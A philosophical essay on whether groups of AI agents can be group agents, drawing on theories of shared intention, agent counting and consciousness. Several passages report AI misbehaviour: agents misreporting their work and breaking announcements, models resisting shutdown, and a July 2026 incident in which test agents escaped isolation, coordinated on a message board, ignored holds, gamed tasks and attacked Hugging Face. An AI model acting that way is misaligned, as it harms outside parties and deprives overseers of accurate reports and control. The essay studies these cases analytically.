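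Halpern and Moses's result is about gaining common knowledge, but a group may have some from the start. According to Spiegel, the anthropologist Michael Tomasello thinks large human groups rely on conventions that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone knows. An engineer could come close to this by giving all six agents the same instructions, including a true statement that all six have received them. She could also avoid the problem by storing the file format in a single setting that both coding agents read. The formats would then always match, but the agents would no longer need to know anything about each other, so the match would not be evidence of shared agency.

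### What the release team does when a plan fails

To test Cohen and Levesque's condition, the engineer could privately show one coding agent that the repair is impossible, perhaps because the program depends on a library that nobody can change. If the agents have a joint goal, that agent should tell the other in time to stop it wasting effort. She should repeat the experiment with nobody else working on the repair, because an agent that writes the same report in both cases may only have a habit of writing reports.

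She also has to compare each report with what the agent did. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites recent studies of agents that claimed to have done work they hadn't, or wrote reports that didn't match their own action logs. The paper itself is about whether agents know what they can do. For example, a coding agent might sincerely offer to watch the tests overnight, even though it stops running as soon as it sends the message.

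To test Grosz and Kraus's condition, the engineer could remove a permission that one coding agent needs and leave it with the other. Helping should take the second agent some effort and do nothing to advance its own task. If it helps only when its instructions mention helping, the instructions explain the result more simply than an intention that its partner succeed. Some designs don't allow this test. The workers in Anthropic's 2025 research system, for example, couldn't coordinate with each other, so none could have helped a stalled partner.

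Offering members of a group a private reward for quitting tests whether they are committed. Tomasello's interpretation of chimpanzee hunts, reported by Spiegel, shows why such a test is useful. Chimpanzees chasing a monkey spread out around it as if they had a common plan, but once one catches it, each tries to take the whole carcass. Tomasello concludes that each was hunting for itself all along.

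In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents broke their public announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose its action. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game in which it mostly kept its word | A game in which it mostly broke it |
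|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link: broke 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma: broke 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link: broke 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma: broke 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons: broke 10.2% | El Farol Bar: broke 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. An agent that expects the others to keep their word usually gains nothing by doing less than it announced, so its honesty there doesn't show that it can resist temptation. The Diner's Dilemma is a better test because the agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each does best for itself by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. Groups of Claude agents all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds.

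The rates don't simply measure selfishness. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if they had all ordered the expensive one. The announcements were also free and non-binding, so breaking one did not break a joint commitment. To test whether agents keep joint commitments, the engineer would first have the coding agents agree to finish a repair together, then offer one of them a higher personal score for switching to an easier task. An agent that followed Gilbert's rule would ask its partner before leaving.

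Mixed groups had the further problem that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Agents can hardly commit jointly if they don't agree on what counts as a commitment. A release team built on one model may avoid this problem.

Gilbert's account also predicts that members will object when someone quits. Shi and colleagues had agents rate their trust in one another from 1 to 5 after each round, and GPT-5.2's ratings stayed close to 1 in the Diner's Dilemma, where nearly every agent broke its word. But each agent used its ratings only to form its own next plan, so a low rating was a private loss of trust rather than an objection. The engineer would need to see whether the abandoned coding agent complains to the one that left but doesn't complain about an agent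 that never agreed to take part.

### Does a group agent need a shared intention?

Someone who thinks AI agents fail these tests, or that passing them proves nothing, might argue as follows:

- A group agent needs a shared intention.
- A shared intention needs members with intentions.
- AI members have no intentions.
- Therefore no group of AI agents is a group agent.

The first premise conflicts with the definition in List and Pettit's 2011 book. They require a group to meet the usual three conditions for agency, "however this is achieved" (quoted in Spiegel). That allows for group agents whose members don't jointly intend anything, and Pettit's ant colony would be one. Jørgensen and colleagues also leave shared intention out of their test, since they don't require the members to model one another's minds.

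Human groups can have aims that their members don't share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the United States pays for research in physics to win the space race against the Soviet Union. A graduate student takes the money and works on rockets, but cares only about a career and a mortgage. The country may be pursuing victory in space even though the student is not. Pettit thinks human members have to go along with a group's requirements intentionally, but the student can do that without sharing the country's goal.

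A shared intention can even weaken the case for a group agent. If all three reviewers aim to keep the team's judgements consistent, their individual aims may explain the consistency, and we have less reason to credit the team with a mind of its own.

The second premise has wide support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most philosophers in this debate accept some version of the thesis that intentional states belong to individuals. The reply that a shared intention belongs to the group itself already assumes that the group can intend. Seumas Miller explains joint action by a common end that each member has, and he doesn't count this end as an intention. His view is little help in defending AI groups, because a critic who denies that AI agents have intentions will probably deny that they have ends.

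Searle would accept the third premise whatever the agents did, since he denies that machines have any intentionality of their own. A functionalist would ask whether anything in the agents plays the role of an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes this role as guiding a person's activities, structuring her desires and helping her to coordinate with others. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes a way to measure part of this role. It counts an agent as committed if the agent's behaviour keeps making the goal likely until the agent has reason to think it has reached the goal or can't.

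By this standard the evidence is mixed. When agents in Shi and colleagues' games broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the change in more than 90% of cases. An agent's private plan could therefore predict its action when its public statement did not, which is some evidence that the plan worked as an intention. But the researchers warn that a written plan may not reflect the processes that produced the action. Wei and colleagues' results are evidence against intention, because an agent that drops a promise nobody cancelled doesn't have a very stable intention.

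But some of those agents became more reliable when they kept a written record, and people also use diaries to stick to their plans. The release team's task board could serve the same purpose. If the engineer wiped every member's memory each night during a month-long repair, no member would remember the plan from one day to the next, but the plan on the board would still guide the team's work. It would then be easier to say that the team intended to finish the repair than that any member did.

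## Counting agents among copies and coordinators

If a team can follow a plan that none of its members remembers, it is hard to count the agents carrying it out. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, and the copies consult another company's model and pass small jobs to cheaper ones. Three months later, the FBI tells her that one of these systems used a network without authorization. To find out which agent did it, she first has to decide whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

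We can count the release team in several ways if all six members run on one model:

| What we count | Agents in the release team |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Running copies | 6 |
| Decision-makers, if the coordinating agent decides everything | 1, with the other five as its tools |
| Running copies, plus the team itself | 7 |

### Models, machines and conversations

The model, the fixed set of numbers that training produces, is the easiest thing to count. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers to treating it as the agent. First, a model is an abstract function, which needn't be running anywhere. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn. Third, one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it does.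 In the release team, for example, the coding agents try to get a change accepted while the reviewers look for reasons to reject it.

We normally count people by counting bodies, but counting machines doesn't work for AI agents. A company may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. If each machine were an agent, an AI reviewer could become a different agent between two messages.

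Beckmann and Butlin defend counting running copies, or "virtual instances", each of which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware runs it. We have counted the release team's six members this way so far. The difficult case is a conversation that switches from one model to another. Chalmers thinks the same agent continues, because the new model takes over the conversation from the old one, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new agent begins.

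Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the model's unchanging weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and that this is too little for anything with a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on its own earlier processing through a mechanism called attention. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and is processing the next, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to its earlier processing, each carrying 128 numbers.

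Birch could answer that a computer can delete those numbers and recalculate them from the transcript and the weights, so they hold no extra information. That may matter for consciousness, one of his concerns, but it matters less for agency in List's minimal sense. If a reviewer's conclusion that a change is dangerous leads it to vote against the change ten messages later, it makes no difference whether the computer stored or recalculated the intermediate results.

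### Counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues want to know which agents the law would have to punish to deter bad behaviour, so they count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law then has to treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

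The same idea suggests a test for copies. An agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal after it stops running. If all the copies of a model shared one set of goals, they would have little reason to resist the end of one conversation, because the other copies could still pursue those goals. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't reduce the risk as intended if the goals belong to separate conversations and not to the weights.

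An engineer could try this on the release team by telling a coding agent, halfway through a repair, that she is about to stop it, and adding in some runs that another copy will finish the work. If the agent objects only when nobody else will finish, it seems to care about the repair and not about its own survival. But two copies that share this goal may also have separate goals, such as passing their own evaluations, so they could behave like one agent on some matters and two on others.

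The count could also depend on what the agent has learned to regard as itself. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguishes six possibilities: the weights, a single instance, the collective, a lineage, a character, and the model together with the system around it. The research tests whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. If an instruction alone can move the boundary, whoever writes the instructions partly determines the number of agents.

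### Rovane's deliberative point of view

The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that human agents have no fixed boundaries either. On her view, an agent exists wherever there is one deliberative point of view, a set of thoughts from which deliberation and action proceed. What unifies it is a commitment to reaching all-things-considered judgements, which are judgements about what would be best in the light of everything the agent thinks. This involves at least three activities:

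- resolving contradictions among its beliefs and ranking its priorities
- identifying its options
- working out what all its thoughts together imply about which option is best.

An agent may often fail at this. It only has to be committed to the ideal, so that it can recognise its failures and criticise itself for them.

Metapsychology's review of Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* compares her view with two others. Locke counted persons by unity of consciousness, and animalists say that a person just is a human animal. On Rovane's view, there can be more or fewer persons than human bodies.

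Rovane's example of a group agent is her own philosophy department at Columbia when it revised its PhD requirements. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted serious logic, and Rovane wanted nothing beyond the dissertation. Voting on each requirement separately could have produced an incoherent list. She says they needed instead to pool everyone's considerations and work out what followed from all of them. For example, if a language requirement is useless without a high standard, they needed to consider whether the same is true of logic. Rovane claims that when she took part in this reasoning, the thoughts were literally the department's and not hers.

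One person can also contain several agents. A teenager might live in a very traditional immigrant home and attend an elite New York high school. Rovane allows that there may be two agents if she reasons from one point of view at home and another at school.

This standard is stricter than List and Pettit's, which allows a group to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. Rovane objects that people who vote the same way may have different reasons, which leaves the group with no reasons of its own to explain its decision or guide the next one. Suppose the release team holds back a version because it uses an untested library. On Rovane's account, the team has to consider that reason again when the next version uses another untested library. If the reviewers approve that version without noticing any conflict with the earlier decision, the team lacks a point of view even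 though it has a voting procedure.

Rovane's account also explains why agreement among copies is weak evidence of group agency. In the political theories of Rousseau and Rawls, as she reads them, each citizen reasons separately and reaches the same basic principles. Any citizen could stand in for all the others, so Rovane considers this at best a limiting case of group agency. Three reviewers running on one model are in the same position if they read the same file and reach the same verdict. If each reviewer knew facts the others didn't, a decision that combined those facts would be better evidence that the group has a single point of view.

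If six copies reasoned as one, it is unclear whether there would still be six agents. Rovane thinks that members of a group agent give up part of their separate agency, and that a group that completely absorbed them would be a single agent with several bodies. On an opposing view, closely connected, moderately selfless members can form such a group and remain rational agents themselves, so we could count seven agents in the release team. If a reviewer helped the team reach a decision and then gave the user its own reasons for overruling it, that would be some evidence for the higher count.

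Another approach is to trace continuity, as we do when we say that a company survives changes of staff. But copying causes a problem that companies rarely face. If an operator duplicates all six agents and their task board, both teams continue the original equally well, and they can't both be identical to it. Rovane doesn't need to say which is the original, because there are two points of view once each team makes decisions without considering what the other knows. Her account is less clear about two teams that occasionally exchange notes.

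### Whether the members are stable enough to count

All these ways of counting assume that the members last long enough to have goals or a point of view. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt this. They argue that anything we call an agent must meet four conditions:

- We can distinguish it from its surroundings and from other agents.
- It remains the same agent from moment to moment, even as it adapts.
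- We can recognise it as the same agent in separate runs.
- Its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

They think language-model agents struggle with all four because of how the underlying models work. A model has no access to earlier calls unless someone supplies their text again. It generates words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Small changes in the wording of a request can also have large effects on the answer. And the model's only contact with the world is through text, which may leave out or distort what matters.

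Their case rests mainly on argument, supported by earlier studies of inconsistent answers and of prompts that get round a model's safety training. They start with a model that has no memory or tools. An observer then has only one question and one answer, too little to identify any agent apart from the model. Adding the conversation history makes the answers more coherent, but the apparent persistence then depends on whoever chooses, shortens or edits that history.

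Some of these points are weaker than others. A person may also answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, and we don't conclude that she is a different agent. It matters more whether her goals change without a reason. The model lacks memory, but an agent that keeps notes and reads them may not. But the notes create a vulnerability that people don't have to the same degree. An operator could delete a promise from a coding agent's notes, and the agent would have no way of knowing that it had made the promise.

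Newer evidence on consistency is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on personas, which are patterns of behaviour that researchers can trace to directions in a model's internal activity. When researchers train a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, it can start behaving maliciously in unrelated conversations. This consistency suggests that a model can have a character that recurs across conversations, so Beckmann and Butlin treat personas as another candidate for what to count. However, Wei and colleagues' agents sometimes dropped promises that nobody had cancelled.

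A group might be more stable than its members. Perrier and Bennett note that corporations, which also have no body, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of losing track of its goal each time it restarts. The chance that it loses the goal at some point in 20 restarts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If six such agents restart together, and those that still have the goal correct the others unless at least four have lost it, the chance that the team loses the goal at some point in 20 restarts is only about 0.2%.

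That figure holds only if the agents lose the goal independently. If all six read the same misleading entry on the task board, they may lose it together. So a shared record can make a group much more stable than its members or just as easy to derail.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for AI groups that would encourage stability. AI agents would run a company that people own, and the company could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The company would own the money and computing power the agents need, so the agents in charge would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies that shared control with agents that had different goals would run out of resources. This prediction is plausible, but human companies can survive for years with divided managers, so competition might not produce coherent goals quickly.

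### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines how the agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

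About 95% of those agents ran on one research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. So we could count two models, about 1,200 running copies, or perhaps a single group. Each name on the board usually referred to the same agent throughout, which is some evidence against Perrier and Bennett's worry that we can't tell such agents apart.

One explanation is that similar agents were reacting alike to the same situation, like the people who all run for shelter in Searle's park. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and tried to pass anyway. Two agents independently set up message boards about five hours apart. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents often understood very short messages with almost no context, and METR suggests that running on the same or similar models may have helped. Of 533 agents that had already been on the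 board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

But similarity doesn't explain how the agents divided the work. About 25,000 messages were addressed to particular agents. Nobody posted in the first mailbox. Mailboxes spread later, after one agent told others about its own and another copied the design. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes so that it could take over the research. The newcomer chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder and started assigning work to others.

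This newcomer was an important coordinator, but it was far from controlling everything the other agents did. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it, often through other agents that had passed on part of their own assignments.

Several episodes fit the reading that many agents were acting together. One team had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and B stopped responding, another member, D, looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown so others could object, and then restored the file. B later thanked D for taking over. Another agent discovered that its line of work had become impossible and told the board, as Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint goals requires.

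The agents often cooperated poorly. They could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to block a plan, but some ignored the holds. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures show that these agents thought it was important to know which of them was speaking.

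The best evidence for a single group agent is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the collective. This resembles the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. But the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, which had less to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment later abandoned its own attempt because it thought the benefit to others didn't justify the risk to its task. Agents also traded favours, which they would have had less reason to do if they shared all their goals. At least one refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

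Rovane's standard also counts against calling the whole board a single agent. Small teams like B and D's sometimes weighed reasons together and used past decisions to guide new ones, but METR describes nothing comparable for the board as a whole. Rovane doesn't offer her account as a realistic model for very large groups, and she thinks the case for calling a group an agent gets weaker as the group works less like the one she describes.

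The board had some of the stability of an institution. When a technical reset returned an agent to an earlier state, the agent lost its recent memories, but its messages stayed on the board. On July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven main coordinators that METR identified, and activity fell sharply. By the next day another agent had become an important coordinator, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. This could be an organisation replacing its staff, or new agents finding useful notes.

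On this evidence, many agents most likely acted together in overlapping teams, helped by their similarity. The case is somewhat weaker because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse most of the records, and it warns that their analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

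Experiments in a sealed environment, with harmless tasks, could separate the three readings:

| What researchers change | If similar agents react alike | If many agents act together | If the group is one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They block all messages | Most agents behave much as before | The division of work breaks down | The division of work breaks down |
| They offer one agent a certain pass on its own task if it quits | It leaves without telling anyone | It tells its partners, or asks them first | It stays if the group's plan needs it |
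| They give two distant teams conflicting facts | Each agent uses the fact it has | Each team uses its own fact | The group settles the conflict, and both teams use the result |
| They remove the main coordinators | Little changes | Some teams stall and others continue | Other agents take over and continue the same plan |

The existing records could also help, because METR traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Researchers could check whether agents changed course before or after reading a particular announcement, and could compare the GPT-5.6 Sol agents with the rest. If both models responded to the same messages in the same way, shared weights would be a less likely explanation. Rerunning the events with the original agents will be harder, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it to researchers.

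## The objection that the agency is only as-if

Suppose someone ran those experiments on a large group of AI agents and every result favoured the reading that the group is one agent. A critic could accept all of this and still hold that the group only behaves as if it had beliefs and goals. More tests of the same kind wouldn't persuade this critic, who doubts that any amount of organisation can produce a real belief. (Moen's objection is different, because it rests on whether we need the group to explain what happens and not on what minds are.)

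### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle illustrates the distinction behind this objection with thirst. A thirsty person's desire to drink is about drinking even if nobody else knows of it. It has original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, he is comparing dry grass to a person. The lawn doesn't want anything, so its intentionality is only as-if. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's theory holds that the derived meaning of language depends on the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

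Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, uses this distinction against corporations. We can extend his argument to any group:

- An agent must really have beliefs and goals, and not just as-if ones.
- Only a conscious mind really has beliefs and goals.
- A group has no conscious mind of its own.
- Therefore no group is an agent.

Fourie reports that Velasquez thinks people sometimes describe a company as having intentions, by analogy with a person, and sometimes prescribe that it be treated as if it had them, as the law can do. Velasquez cites press reports about National Semiconductor, a chip maker that pleaded guilty in 1984 over faked tests. In his view, individual members always cause such acts, so the intention to deceive belonged to the people who faked the tests.

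List can accept the first premise, because he thinks agents really have beliefs and goals. He and other functionalists reject the second. Searle's best-known argument for the second premise is his 1980 Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. But he understands none of it, and a computer does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

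A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. This resembles List and Pettit's claim that a group can hold a judgement that its members reject. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

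This answer assumes that the man must share any understanding inside him. Rovane allows for two agents in one human body, and a functionalist can say that the man would be running a second agent whose beliefs he doesn't share. If so, the example shows that a part can lack understanding, which everyone already accepts about neurons, but it doesn't settle whether the whole understands.

Dennett questions whether human beliefs and goals are original in Searle's sense. Suppose you want to live until the 25th century, so you hibernate inside a robot that has to find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what it will face, so you build it to make its own plans. By Searle's standard, the robot's goals all derive from yours. But natural selection produced people in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. So if the robot's goals aren't real because of their origin, ours don't seem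 to be either.

Searle can reply that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, and that brains produce original intentionality through their biological powers. He leaves it to scientists to find out which powers those are. Until they do, we can't check whether a computer or a group of computers lacks them.

The functionalist can also explain how the lawn differs from the release team. A dry lawn can't look for water or be wrong about whether it has rained. The team can list a failing test as passing, act on that entry, then discover and correct the mistake. Calling the lawn thirsty adds nothing to the fact that the grass is dry, but the team's record helps explain why it published a broken version.

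### Whether language models mean anything by their words

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's distinction to language models. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature of the room, but only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, and it would be odd to call it mistaken. Keshet thinks that a language model's words have the same borrowed meaning. His argument runs:

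- Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
- Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
- This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
- Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own.
- Therefore they aren't morally responsible for anything.

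Agency in List's minimal sense doesn't require moral responsibility, so the fourth premise matters most here. Keshet writes about single models, but if he is right about them, no member of the release team believes or intends anything.

Keshet defends the fourth premise by describing how models work. They learn to predict the next word in human text, which rewards them for matching patterns and not for truth. They then write by picking each word from a set of probabilities, and he argues that this randomness is not choice. This describes the first stage of training well, but developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success, such as code that passes its tests. The model's behaviour therefore depends on results in a way that Keshet's description leaves out, though this doesn't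 prove that the model means anything.

The point about randomness is correct but limited. If a coding agent picks at random between two equally good repairs, chance determines which one it tries first, but not whether it tests that repair and tries the other if the first fails.

Keshet also argues that a model trained on text has only symbols that refer to other symbols. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that illustrates this. An octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people and learns to impersonate one of them. It chats convincingly until a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. The release team is better placed than the octopus because it can run the program and see whether the saved file is corrupted.

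Training on prediction alone can also produce internal states that represent something. In a study that Freire and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. So the representation guided the model's moves, as List's definition requires. But Othello is a small, closed world, and Freire and colleagues conclude there is still no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

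Keshet argues against functionalists that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. Most functionalists would agree, because they also require the right internal organisation, which excludes Block's look-up table. They would ask what "meaningful to the system" adds. It could mean that the system uses the state to pursue its goals and can correct it when it is wrong, which an engineer can test. If it instead means that the system must experience the state as meaningful, the argument depends on whether agents have to be conscious.

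### Agents that keep themselves going

Enactivists give a different reason for denying that AI groups are agents. They start with simple living things such as bacteria. A bacterium produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and the membrane in turn lets the processes inside continue. It swims towards sugar because it will die without food. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, set out three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde drew from such cases in 2009:

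- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and doesn't depend on an observer to draw its boundary.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system changes its relationship with its surroundings, and these changes come more from within than from outside.
- **Normativity.** The system has goals that arise from what it needs in order to continue existing.

The objection is that every agent must meet these conditions and that AI groups don't. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded that single language models don't meet them either. Stapleton and Froese say that neither software groups nor the programs in them meet the conditions, because neither create their own boundaries or goals.

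The release team gets its boundary from its operator and its goals from its user. It does somewhat better on the second condition, because it may look for a bug in many places without anyone directing it. But it doesn't need to fix the bug to go on existing.

Some collectives come much closer to agency. Stapleton and Froese consider a flock of birds, which a simulation can reproduce with three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and stay near the centre. They can't rule out that a flock is an individual, and it seems to move itself more than its surroundings move it. But they think it fails the third condition, because it lasts exactly as long as the birds follow the rules and has no way to adjust its own workings in order to survive.

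Ant colonies are a stronger case for collective agency. Chemical markers separate members from outsiders, guards defend the boundary, and the ants respond to the colony's temperature and food supply in ways that keep it going. The colony is still loosely integrated, since it can move to a new nest only if each ant walks there. A human body may have the opposite problem, because it controls its cells so tightly that it can make some of them kill themselves, and it is unclear whether such cells are still agents. Stapleton and Froese consider the colony, which lies between these cases, the clearest example of a collective agent. They also suggest that a country might qualify, since its institutions outlast the people in them and it deals with other countries in its own right.

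They don't exclude artificial agents in principle, although they knew of none in 2015. They would call a system a "multi-system agent" if it met all three conditions but arose from interactions among programs that aren't agents themselves. On their account, such a system would be a real agent but not a collective one, because they reserve the term "collective agency" for agents whose parts are also agents.

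A release team could come closer to having collective agency of its own if it earned enough to pay for its computing, replaced members that failed, decided who could join, and changed its products when its income fell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had one small part of this when some began signing messages, which helped others recognise the sender, much as ants recognise nestmates. An operator's ability to switch such a team off would not show that its agency is only as-if, since a beekeeper has the same power over a hive.

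A functionalist would question whether an agent's goals have to come from its own survival. The staff of an election campaign may plan from the start to close it the day after the vote. The campaign still raises money, tracks opinion and changes its strategy, and nobody could explain these actions by its need to survive. An enactivist can consistently answer that only the people who run the campaign are agents, but then has to give up the explanations that led List to believe in group agents.

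The enactive standard also has the odd consequence that an AI team that resisted shutdown to protect itself would come closer to being an agent than one that pursued the same task just as flexibly but stopped when told to. This may be the right result if we want to know how much a system resembles a living thing. But an engineer needs to know a team's goals to predict what either team will do.

### Whether an agent has to be conscious

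The remaining objection is that an agent must be conscious, no group of AI systems is conscious, and so no such group is an agent.

In support of the first premise, Searle points out that you believe Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. He thinks this state counts as a belief because it is the kind of state that can become conscious. If nothing could ever bring it to mind, it would just be a fact about your brain, like the level of some chemical.

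List's conditions for agency leave consciousness out, because a state can represent the world and guide action whether or not the system experiences anything. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), he argues tentatively that companies and states are agents, with goals, but aren't conscious. He uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. The parts of a person's brain are far more closely integrated than the people in a company.

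Pettit replies that we ascribe agency without knowing what a system is made of. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, but he could still tell what his students wanted or believed. If describing a system as an agent has worked so far, we need a reason to stop when we learn that it has unfamiliar parts. The marionette gives us such a reason, because its operator's goals explain its movements. Learning that a system consists of silicon, or of many people, doesn't show that someone else's goals explain what it does.

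A critic can answer that we recognise other people as agents because we assume they are conscious, as we are. This may be true of people, but it is less plausible for companies, since a customer can demand a refund from a company without first deciding whether it is conscious.

The second premise is plausible for current systems but unproven. Freire and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. These figures concern AI systems in general, not groups of them. A group could be conscious without conscious members if the right kind of organisation is enough for consciousness, just as a brain can be conscious without conscious neurons.

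Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that materialists cannot easily dismiss the idea that a country could be conscious. Materialists think that people and other animals are conscious because of how their physical parts work. To explain what matters about those parts, they usually point to their ability to process a great deal of information, monitor the system itself, and respond flexibly to the world. The United States does all of this. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, it keeps track of its own population and economy, and it reacts to threats and shortages.

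Schwitzgebel challenges the intuition that a conscious being can't have parts scattered over a continent. He imagines intelligent squid-like aliens whose brains extend through their limbs. They can detach their limbs and keep them connected by light signals. He also imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and carry millions of ants in place of neurons. If these creatures talked, built cities and made friends, few materialists would deny that they were conscious. So neither gaps between a being's parts nor insects among them can rule out consciousness.

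Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the United States is conscious. A reader can treat the conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism, or look for a principle that excludes the country but not the aliens. One candidate is that no conscious thing can have other conscious things as parts. Block had already raised a problem for such rules with an example in which tiny conscious creatures gradually take over the work of the particles in your body, without changing how your brain works. It would be strange if you stopped being conscious because those creatures were conscious.

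This rule excludes companies and countries because their members are conscious, but it doesn't exclude a group of AI agents that aren't conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, however, hold that ordinary computers have almost no consciousness whatever program they run, because of how their circuits connect.

Schwitzgebel's argument only weakly supports the idea in the case of the release team. It means that a materialist can't reject the idea just because the six members run on separate machines. The materialist can still point out that six agents sending short messages exchange far less information than the parts of a brain or the people of a country.

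### Whether companies and AI groups stand or fall together

A sceptic may want to accept that companies are agents but deny that AI groups are, because a company's members have minds. Perhaps a company's beliefs and goals get their intentionality from those minds, a source that an AI group lacks.

Searle and Velasquez can't defend companies by appealing to borrowed intentionality, because they count it as derived. A shopping list borrows its meaning from the person who wrote it, but has no desires of its own. If a company's beliefs are borrowed in the same sense, Velasquez is right that it doesn't really have any.

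The sceptic could say instead that a company believes something when the right members believe it. But List and Pettit showed that a panel that votes separately on three conditions can decide to ship a version that every member thinks it should hold back. The sceptic can't then explain the panel's belief that it should ship by pointing to members who share it.

The panel does borrow from its members in a weaker sense. Their understanding of the conditions and the rule that connects them explains what the panel's decision is about. But whether the decision is the panel's depends on the procedure and on what happens afterwards. An AI team can have the same procedure, and its words can also get their meaning from people, including those who wrote its training text and the user who sent the request.

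The sceptic may object that the people who supply the meaning are outside the AI team, but meaning can come from outside a company too, and it is hard to see why an AI team would be different. A company's charter can get its meaning from founders who died long ago, and its engineers may use technical terms that only outside experts could define.

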